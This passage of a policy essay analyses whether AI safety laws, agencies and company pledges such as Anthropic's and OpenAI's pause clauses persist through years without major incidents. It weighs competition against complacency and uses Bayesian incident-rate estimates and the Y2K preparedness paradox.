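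Democratic legislatures passed all three state acts, and none of those legislatures looks likely to change hands in the next five years. CAISI is more exposed because the Commerce Department created its predecessor in 2023 without a statute, and a new president could reorganize it. But it has already survived one change of party in the White House. Its new name alone would not count as a termination under Lewis's definition, because it stayed in the same department.

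Neither Lewis nor Carpenter and Lewis measured public attention, so their studies can't show directly that agencies survive its loss. Evidence from Britain suggests that attention can even put agencies at risk. According to PoliSciData's *Ministers Prioritize Scrapping Agencies Over Performance*, Oliver James and colleagues (2016) found that ministers often ended agencies their predecessors had created, and did so more when media attention was high. A small AI testing office might be safer if few people outside the field had heard of it.

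### Who would defend AI oversight?

Auditors have the most direct financial interest because Illinois will require yearly audits. The audits don't start until 2028, so auditors have little business to protect yet, and the market may stay small. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year, the market would be worth $30 million a year, or 6% of the revenue that makes a single developer "large" under SB 53. Big accounting firms would be useful allies if they entered the market, since they already employ lobbyists. But they would have more reason to defend the requirement to hire an auditor than strict audits, because the companies they audit would be paying them.

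Outside evaluators also gain work and influence from oversight. But many need developers' permission to test unreleased models, so they have a reason not to campaign too hard against those companies. Government evaluators are more independent of developers but less free to lobby.

Companies that already comply might want the rules to stay so that their competitors have to comply too. But writing a safety framework and filing reports is cheap for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and an AI company could stop publishing its framework and lose almost nothing. An airline that has bought planes for a new route network would lose much more if the rules changed back. Developers that face several state laws might also prefer a single federal law, even a weaker one.

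State attorneys general are probably the strongest defenders. They have permanent offices and their own lawyers, most are elected, and a case against a famous company brings publicity. The eight who sued OpenAI in October did not need a frontier AI law. Attorneys general have more to gain from suing on behalf of a grieving family than from checking whether a developer ran every test in its framework, so they may not use SB 53 much. But they would resist a federal law that took away their power to sue AI companies, and that resistance could help state safety laws.

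The public would gain most from preventing a disaster, but each person's share is small and invisible, while a few rich companies bear the cost. Patashnik and Kent Weaver consider this combination a warning sign. Patashnik advises lawmakers to make programs with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible, preferably lasting at least a decade. That is a reason not to put a sunset provision in an AI safety law.

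Together these groups could probably protect existing laws from a legislature that had lost interest. They look too weak to stop a determined majority, especially in Congress, where developers can spend far more on lobbying than auditors and evaluators can.

### When an agency survives but does little

The main objection to the persistence view is that a law or agency can survive without accomplishing much. Kelman reports that most of the reforms in Patashnik's book lost much of their force, sometimes without being repealed. One way this happens is what Patashnik calls "smothering," where the reform remains but later policies destroy its spirit.

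The parts of a law that cost somebody money tend to be vulnerable. The Affordable Care Act survived a decade of Republican attacks, but Congress repealed its tax on expensive health plans and its independent payment board. Patashnik notes that economists who helped design the law had considered such measures among the most important for controlling costs. If AI laws follow this pattern, Illinois could lose its audits while companies keep publishing frameworks.

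Moving an agency can weaken it too. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* recounts how the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost its separate identity in 1999, when the State Department absorbed its functions. Arms control work continued, but inside a department with many other priorities. Lewis argues that an agency's location affects policy because it determines which politicians can influence the agency.

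Carpenter and Lewis gave three reasons for setting the objection aside. They think budget cuts rarely leave an agency effectively dead, and they point out that such cuts often come before formal termination, in which case the survival figures eventually include them. They also argue that these informal endings would look much like formal ones in a statistical model. But they did not count such cases. The two possible examples they name, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, were both regulators, the kind of agency that matters most here.

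A better reply is that even an unenforced law is useful when attention returns. Suppose California's attorney general brings no cases under SB 53 for four years, and then a developer hides a serious loss of control over one of its models. The attorney general could open a case immediately, using the developer's published framework and past incident reports as evidence. If the legislature had repealed the law, it would have to pass a new one, which usually could not punish what the developer had already done.

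## The view that competition, not calm, weakens commitments

A company can weaken its own pledge more easily than a legislature can weaken a statute, and it may have reasons to do so that are unrelated to public attention. Suppose a developer needs three months to finish the safeguards for a new model, and its closest rival is two months behind. If the developer keeps a promise to wait, the rival gets to market first, whereas with a year's lead the developer could wait and still release first.

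People who hold the competition view attribute most erosion of safety commitments to this pressure. They expect companies to weaken their promises when rivals are close, whether the previous year was quiet or full of alarming incidents. Governments can add to the pressure, since one that fears falling behind another country has little reason to insist on a delay. If they are right, the length of a quiet period matters less to a forecast than the number of developers near the frontier and whether any rule binds all of them.

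### Voluntary commitments since 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first set of promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September. Apple joined in July 2024, and *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

The companies made eight commitments, including to have people attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to check whether the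 companies kept them. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments, which still formally exist.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each made a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards are inadequate, and promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company now called Z.ai both signed, but neither had published a framework more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Because these two companies never carried out the promise to publish, neither calm nor competition can have eroded it.

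The latest promises came on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. President Trump published it the same day as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems, undergo outside assessments, and have a board-level committee review progress.

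As Duball describes them in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, none of the accord's four points is a pledge to pause. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's, and the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as "in many ways a positive step" but saw unanswered questions.

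The public can at least read the accord. In August the White House discussed with several developers a separate framework for vetting their models before release, but it had no plans to publish the document, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. If companies or officials quietly relaxed that framework during a calm year, outsiders would have no published original to compare with the new version.

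### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had made public by the end of 2024.

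The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, which leaves Amazon and Google with one each:

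(3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 16 ≈ 17%

The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof, and a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically.

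These results don't fit a simple version of the competition view. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. If rivalry alone made companies break their promises, those competing hardest should have done worst. But these six are also large or well funded, and the promises suited their businesses better than they suited Adobe's, for example. The study also measured compliance only once, so it can't show whether compliance was rising or falling.

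### The retreat from pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, does repeat its scoring. Its July 2026 index, the fourth edition, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Institute staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

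The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long wanted aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades. The finding on pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare a company's old framework with its new one.

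The overall grades hardly changed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades from the winter edition, OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, and Meta rose from D to D+. Because experts weigh the 37 indicators as they see fit, a company can drop its most demanding promise and make up for it on other indicators, so the grades are a poor measure of erosion, though the text behind them is useful.

### Anthropic's pause clause in 2023 and 2026

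Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The levels were based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. In a later statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

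Anthropic considered competition when it wrote the policy. A footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and it would explain why in public as far as possible.

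The next versions of the policy loosened smaller commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between some of its tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. But the pause pledge survived. In March 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

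Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong proof that the most capable models are safe is now mostly among the measures for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises unconditionally to maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

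| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | Whenever its safeguards lag behind its models | If it has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| What a rival's dangerous model changes | Nothing, outside an extreme emergency | It can remove the promise to delay |
| Money for a pause | Anthropic plans its finances for one | No equivalent promise |
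| Published results | Test results where possible | Risk reports every three to six months |
| Outside review | No general requirement | Review of some risk reports, and a check on procedures about once a year |

The two remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined roughly as those that could double the pace of AI progress. Suppose Anthropic builds one and cannot yet show that it is safe, while a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to wait. Under version 3.0, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. It would have to explain in a risk report why it went ahead. If the decision depended heavily on what rivals were doing, the report would need approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee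 the company.

That example is probably close to normal for the industry, with several developers near the front and at least one of them careless. The promise tied to competitors' safeguards is especially fragile because it depends on all of them being careful. If five close rivals each had an independent 90% chance of having strong safeguards, all five would have them only 59% of the time.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

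In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, the company blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, it thought a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need government help.

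In the policy, Anthropic also argued more generally that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

That admission weakens the case as evidence for the competition view. Anthropic had put its level 3 safeguards in place alone and, by its own account, at reasonable cost. It gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose, because it expected competition to make the next level too expensive.

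Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, defended it publicly, partly on the grounds that a rigid promise to pause can distort a company's judgment by putting staff under pressure to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the line. A decision made shortly before the change lends this some support. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

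Critics can accept all of that and still object to the remedy. If a company can't be trusted to judge its own models, it could let somebody else judge them, or it could replace vague thresholds with numbers. The Future of Life Institute recommended clearer thresholds and asked Anthropic to restore the pause commitment. The critics also worry that other developers will follow the example, because if every developer promises to be careful only when the others are, all of them can keep their promises without anybody pausing.

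Karnofsky's argument is persuasive about thresholds that nobody can measure, but less so about the footnote on rivals, which Anthropic could have kept even with vaguer thresholds. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to pause, but the original pledge was meant to limit Anthropic's freedom not to. By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic still said it could not commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the industry.

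### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had allowed for competition earlier. Since April 2025, its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

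A rival's release is not enough by itself to meet these conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause lets OpenAI loosen its rules when a rival is careless, but doesn't require it to tighten them when a rival is more cautious. In version 3.0, Anthropic does promise a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

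OpenAI wrote its clause and Anthropic made its changes during a quiet period, but both companies pointed to their rivals, and neither argued that the danger had shrunk. This is probably the best evidence for the competition view, because complacent companies could have cited the absence of disasters. But stated reasons are weak evidence. Because "our competitors might not stop" sounds more responsible than "we stopped worrying", a complacent company would also have reason to cite competition.

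### The case that some changes were improvements

When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, it said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. A company that had missed its deadline would find that explanation convenient, but it may well be right, because three careful tests could easily be more useful than six hurried ones.

Version 3.0 also added duties that the first version lacked. A risk report must cover how a model's abilities and safeguards fit together, and it must state when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models pose just as much. Later in the spring, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Despite its criticisms, the institute's panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and praised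 its arrangements for accountability.

Other companies also improved their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its own to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta described its threats in more detail. The institute noted that these fuller frameworks appeared as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The law seems to have led companies to put more in writing during the same months that they were removing pause pledges.

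One way to tell an improvement from erosion is to ask whether the company would have made the change without rivals. A developer with no competitors might still want fewer and better tests, or replace a rigid checklist with a reasoned argument, but it would have no reason to make pausing depend on competitors. By that standard, most of Anthropic's edits could be improvements, but the change to the pause clause is erosion, as the company's own explanation implies.

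Someone could still prefer version 3.0 overall. If Anthropic would have dropped the old pledge the first time it required a costly delay, the pledge was worth little, and regular reports that outsiders can criticize may be worth more. Nobody can check whether Anthropic would have dropped it, because the company never faced that choice.

### Separating calm from competition

Calm and competition may work together to weaken commitments. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became very capable, the world would "clearly see the dangers" and governments would help with safeguards too hard for one company. That didn't happen, perhaps partly because AI has had no major incident to push Congress to act, as the Exxon Valdez spill did. If a disaster would have led to a federal rule binding every developer, then calm left companies without that rule and free to weaken their commitments under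 competitive pressure.

The change of administration in January 2025 and competition over AI could also explain the missing federal law. Both the new administration and many companies talk about AI as a race. At the White House after the September accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of making sure "we can win" and "win safely". The accord followed months of alarming security incidents, yet Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that the House speaker called agreement on it "elusive". Those incidents were not enough to produce a federal law, though a major one might be.

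State laws complicate the argument further. California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, so its American rivals had to publish safety frameworks too. But the law doesn't require anyone to pause, so it did nothing to keep a company that paused alone from falling behind. A rule relieves competitive pressure on a promise only if it covers the part that puts a company at a disadvantage.

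The effects of competition and calm are hard to separate, mainly because no major incident has ever occurred. Companies made and weakened all of their pause pledges during one long quiet period, so nobody can compare their behavior before and after a major incident. The near misses of 2026 are the closest substitute. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models although its rivals were as close as before. This counts against the view that only competition matters, because an alarming event evidently outweighed it, at least for a while. The September accord fits the competition view better, because six rivals signed together and none of them had to go first.

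One episode could support either view. The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the hack and that the company ignored them. Executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without proper security checks. The executives were probably both hurrying because of rivals and confident because nothing bad had happened yet.

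Better evidence would come from promises that barely slow a company down, such as publishing a whistleblower policy or a list of past incidents. If commitments weaken because people lose interest in quiet years, these promises should decay along with those that delay releases. If competition is the cause, companies should keep them and drop the ones that delay releases. The record up to mid-2026 looks more like the effect of competition, since frameworks got longer while pause pledges got weaker. But legal deadlines also encouraged companies to write more, and three years may be too short for people to lose interest.

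The timing of changes would also help separate the effects of competition and calm. A researcher could list every change to every developer's framework, have people who don't know the dates rate whether each one strengthened or weakened it, and compare the ratings with the months since the last widely reported incident and the developer's lead over its nearest rival. Weakening that follows rivals' releases would point to competition, and weakening that becomes more common as months pass without an incident would point to calm. With only four or five companies and a few changes a year, though, it might take until 2030 to collect enough cases.

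Government testing bodies, which have no commercial rivals, offer another comparison. If they lose at least as much of their funding and staff in quiet years as company safety teams do, competition between companies can't be the whole explanation. Rivalry between countries might still be part of it, because a government can underfund its testers for fear of slowing its own industry.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained. If it delays a model under those conditions, that will support its claim that competition was the obstacle, but competition will be a poor explanation if it releases the model on schedule after several years without a disaster. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the conditions were met, because Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is clear.

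## The view that quiet years justify lighter rules

When Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their pledges, they blamed their rivals and did not argue that the danger had shrunk. Other people argue that it has, or expect to be able to argue this after a few more calm years. If they are right, some of the erosion corrects rules that were too strict, because a safeguard against a small danger still costs money, delays useful products and occupies skilled people who could do something better.

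### Rules written in alarm

The best scholarly argument for loosening rules comes from financial law. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), Roberta Romano argued that Congress passes major financial laws almost only in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. Legislators have to be seen acting, so they adopt proposals that lobbyists and experts already had ready. The laws then stay because they are hard to repeal. In a follow-up, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano called the result a one-way ratchet.

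One example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after several large companies collapsed in accounting scandals. The act's rule on companies' internal financial controls came from a 1991 banking law, and according to Romano, nobody analyzed whether it suited public companies of every size. Exempting just the smallest firms from having auditors vouch for those controls took eight years and another act of Congress.

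Rules written without haste can also fail. International bank regulators spent years negotiating the Basel accords, which set how much capital banks must hold, with plenty of expertise and little press attention. Their rules still encouraged banks around the world to accumulate mortgage assets before the 2008 crisis. Romano argues that even careful rules go out of date because finance changes quickly, partly in response to the rules themselves; this is at least as true of AI.

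The state AI laws fit this pattern only in part. No disaster preceded them, and California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before signing SB 53, so legislators had time to think. But they had no example of the harm they were trying to prevent. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a guess about which models are dangerous, and Illinois borrowed much of its law's text from other states before anyone knew how well that text worked.

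The order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 is a better example of a rule made in alarm. According to the Cato Institute, it barred every foreign national from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order too complex to apply selectively and cut off all its customers. Cato prefers the disclosure requirements in a draft federal bill, because companies would at least know the rules in advance.

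John Coffee, another law professor, disagrees with Romano. He argues that business dominates ordinary politics, so the wider public rarely gets its way except in a crisis, and a calm review would return control of the law to the industry. Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on financial rules all the time, and that businesses often disagree with one another. This reply is weaker for AI, because the auditors and evaluators with a stake in oversight are small and partly dependent on the developers.

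### The case against new AI rules in 2026

President Trump made the bluntest version of the argument that quiet years justify lighter rules in a post on September 21, 2026. He wrote that the people who had predicted death from global warming within twelve years "are now saying that AI is going to kill us" (reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). The post also falsely claimed that the planet was cooling. Even a failed climate forecast would tell us very little about AI.

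Failed forecasts about AI itself will be harder to dismiss. *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September partly because AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by 2030. If humanity survives past 2030, politicians will quote that claim as a failed prediction, even though survival would not refute a claim about what *could* happen.

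David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's technology advisory board, said at a Politico event that developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and liable when something goes wrong, which would make new regulation unnecessary. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* similarly argues for "strategic patience", on the grounds that most supposedly new AI harms are familiar legal problems in a new form.

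Liability has an advantage over rules written in advance because a court can look at what happened. It also costs little in quiet years. But it is weakest for the largest harms, because a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe can't compensate the victims, so developers have too little reason to prevent one. Liability also remains unproven against chatbot companies.

Sacks also accuses the leading developers of self-interest. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling them to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Adam Thierer (2025) gave Congress a related warning about compliance costs, quoting the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". This is a serious objection to licensing, since licensed incumbents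 gain when rivals can't get a license, but a poor one to SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor probably make the strongest case. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that precaution is sometimes right, but argue that restricting an activity before any harm has occurred needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive measure would do. They favor making society resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its network is down has some protection against any hacker, human or AI.

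The earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. It therefore offers only limited support for outright repeal, because anyone who wants less uncertainty should want to keep incident reports and evaluations even while dropping restrictions.

### What five quiet years can rule out

Suppose major incidents occur at random, at the same average rate every year. How high could that rate be if five years pass without one?

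If incidents happen at a rate of 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months on average, each month has about a 95% chance of being quiet. The chance of sixty quiet months in a row is then 0.95^60, or about 5%. By convention, statisticians reject a rate with 95% confidence only if the observed result would have less than a 5% chance of happening at that rate. Five quiet years therefore rule out only rates above roughly 0.6 incidents a year.

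Dividing 3 by the number of quiet years gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the yearly rate of major incidents, so five quiet years give a limit of 0.6. Ruling out a rate of 0.1, or one major incident per decade, would take thirty quiet years.

This is an upper bound, and hardly anyone thinks the true rate is that high. To get an estimate, you have to start with a belief and adjust it, which is what Bayesian statistics does. Take someone who expects about one major incident per decade but is quite unsure. A gamma distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible rate is, can represent that belief. Two numbers define the curve, the "shape" (here 1) and the "rate" (here 10), and dividing one by the other gives the expected number of incidents a year:

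1/10 = 0.1

It helps to think of the two numbers as one imaginary incident in ten imaginary years. To update the belief, add any real incidents to the 1 and the real years to the 10. Five years with no incidents give

1/(10 + 5) = 1/15 ≈ 0.067

So the expected rate falls by a third, and the chance of at least one major incident in the following five years falls from 33% to 25%. That is a real reduction, but this person already gave five quiet years a two-in-three chance at the start.

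### If the danger is growing

In the sum above, a model from 2031 is no more dangerous than one from 2026. If the underlying rate instead grows 30% a year as models become more capable, it will be 1.3 times the first year's rate in year two, 1.69 times in year three, and 3.71 times by year six.

Quiet is now more informative, because the later years were more dangerous and still nothing happened. Measured in first-year danger, the five years count as

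1 + 1.3 + 1.69 + 2.20 + 2.86 ≈ 9.04 years

The estimate for the first year's rate therefore falls to 1/(10 + 9.04), or about 0.053. But the forecast is for year six, when the rate is 3.71 times higher, or about 0.19. After five years without a major incident, this person should therefore expect a rate nearly twice as high as the one they expected at the start.

The result depends on the starting belief:

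| Expected incidents a year at the start | Year six, constant danger | Year six, danger growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.034 |

Quiet years are good evidence only against predictions of frequent disaster. Someone who expected a disaster every two years should be much less worried after five calm ones, even if the danger is growing, while someone who expected one per century has learned almost nothing.

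For the person who started at 0.1, the break-even growth rate is exactly 10% a year. Quiet years should reduce concern if the danger grows more slowly than that, and concern should rise if it grows faster. The 30% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. More capable models and more users raise it, while better safeguards lower it.

The estimated rate of incidents can decide whether a rule is worth keeping. A safeguard might cost $200 million a year and halve the chance of an incident that would do $5 billion of damage. At a rate of 0.1 incidents a year, it prevents $250 million of expected damage a year, which is more than it costs. At 0.067 it prevents only $167 million, and a legislature would be right to drop it. At 0.19 it prevents almost $490 million. Someone who wants to repeal the safeguard and someone who wants to keep it could both be reasoning correctly from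 the same five quiet years.

### The preparedness paradox

These sums also leave out the possibility that the safeguards caused the quiet. If prevention works, nothing happens, and the prevention looks unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox, and people still argue about its best-known example, the Year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem.

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers were going to read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent perhaps $500 billion worldwide checking and replacing software. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

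John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been skeptical beforehand, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money spent on Y2K preparations was wasted. He pointed to countries that did little and had no serious failures. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing.

There was also a sign in 1999 that the fears were exaggerated. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of the failures to occur that year, as companies began their 2000 financial year, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system. Quiggin thought most organizations should have switched to "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break.

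The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* answers that software companies distributed their fixes worldwide, so the people who prepared protected those who didn't. Code reviews and exercises had also found faults that would have caused trouble. Quiggin had considered a version of this reply, and asked why Australia shouldn't then have relied on other countries' work, as Italy did. But if every country had done that, fewer fixes would have been written for any of them to use.

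A writer in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) compared firms that did little and escaped to an uninsured homeowner whose house doesn't burn down. The comparison is a fair defense of the decision to prepare, given what people knew around 1997, but a weaker defense of continuing at full cost through 1999, after a year of evidence had come in. Farhad Manjoo, then *Slate*'s technology columnist, told WNYC Studios' *The Last Worst Time* that Y2K was "a little bit of both", with some overblown alarm and some real problems averted. That summary of the evidence seems about right, and even Quiggin excepted a few critical systems from "fix on failure".

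A lack of incidents can also make wasteful precautions look effective. Quiggin noted that anyone who recommended thorough Y2K repairs was safe from blame, because if nothing broke, the repairs would appear to have worked. Officials declared success, and neither Australia nor the United States seriously compared the costs with the benefits afterwards. An AI safety team could likewise defend a useless test by pointing out that no incident had occurred.

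If every model has a safeguard, quiet years can't show whether it is necessary. The solution is to look for places without the safeguard, as Quiggin did. If some widely used models lack it, and for years nobody manages to do serious harm with them, the safeguard is probably unnecessary at that level of capability.

Y2K was easier to judge than AI in one respect, because the danger had a known date. Within months of January 2000, governments could close their programs and be fairly sure they weren't making a mistake. With AI, the question of whether it is safe to stop comes up again with each more capable model. "Fix on failure" is a sensible policy for a chatbot that gets refunds wrong, but a terrible one for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

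### When quiet should lower concern

A lack of major incidents is most reassuring about models that have been in wide use for years. If millions of people have had access to a model, including some who wanted to misuse it, and investigators would probably have noticed serious harm, its developer could reasonably relax some safeguards. That record is much weaker evidence about a new model with abilities the old one lacked. A legislature could therefore let duties lapse for older models while keeping them for the most capable ones.

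Near misses provide information that a count of disasters leaves out. If there are 20 near misses a year and each has a 1% chance of becoming a major incident, the expected rate is about 0.2 major incidents a year, even if none has happened yet. A fall from 20 near misses to 4, with monitoring as good as before, would be a much better reason for lighter rules than another year without a disaster. But the 1% is hard to estimate, and a near miss that a safeguard stopped is partly evidence that the safeguard works.

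A fall in reported near misses could mean only that companies are reporting less. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives a recent example. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and has not said whether it told European regulators about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks unclear law may be part of the reason. Reporting systems should therefore be among the last things a legislature cuts, because without them it can't tell whether a year with no reported incidents was actually safe.

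The record of 2026 doesn't pass these tests, because near misses were frequent, developers keep releasing new models, and nobody is sure how much goes unreported. That could change by 2031, which would justify lighter rules for some models.

### Four questions that divide the views

Some people expect AI safety commitments to last, and others expect them to fade or give way to competition. Still others expect that loosening them will be justified. History can help answer some of the questions they disagree about.

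1. **What do expiry dates do?** Romano wants crisis laws to expire unless legislators renew them after a review, typically within five or six years. If attention fades, a good law could die that way because nobody bothers to save it. If institutions create their own defenders, renewal may become routine. Even Cato, which likes the draft federal bill's light touch, worries that its three-year expiry dates would make the whole system unstable.

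2. **What does deregulation remove?** If calm years mostly lead legislatures to cut paperwork and badly fitting rules, the case for loosening looks good. It looks bad if they tend to remove the protections that matter, either because those cost industry the most or because governments are competing for business.

3. **Do budgets and staff last as long as the laws?** If money and people disappear first, the view that institutions last is true of the laws and misleading about safety.

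4. **Which safeguards work?** Without an answer, nobody can tell whether erosion is dangerous or sensible. Losing a test that never catches anything would do no harm, however alarming the headline, while losing one that has quietly stopped several disasters could be catastrophic.

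## Do expiry dates end safety laws or renew them?

A law with no expiry date stays in force until its opponents pass a repeal, while a law with a sunset provision ends on a set date unless its supporters pass a renewal. Even if the legislators and their opinions are the same, a sunset provision requires supporters rather than opponents to win a vote, which is hard even for popular measures.

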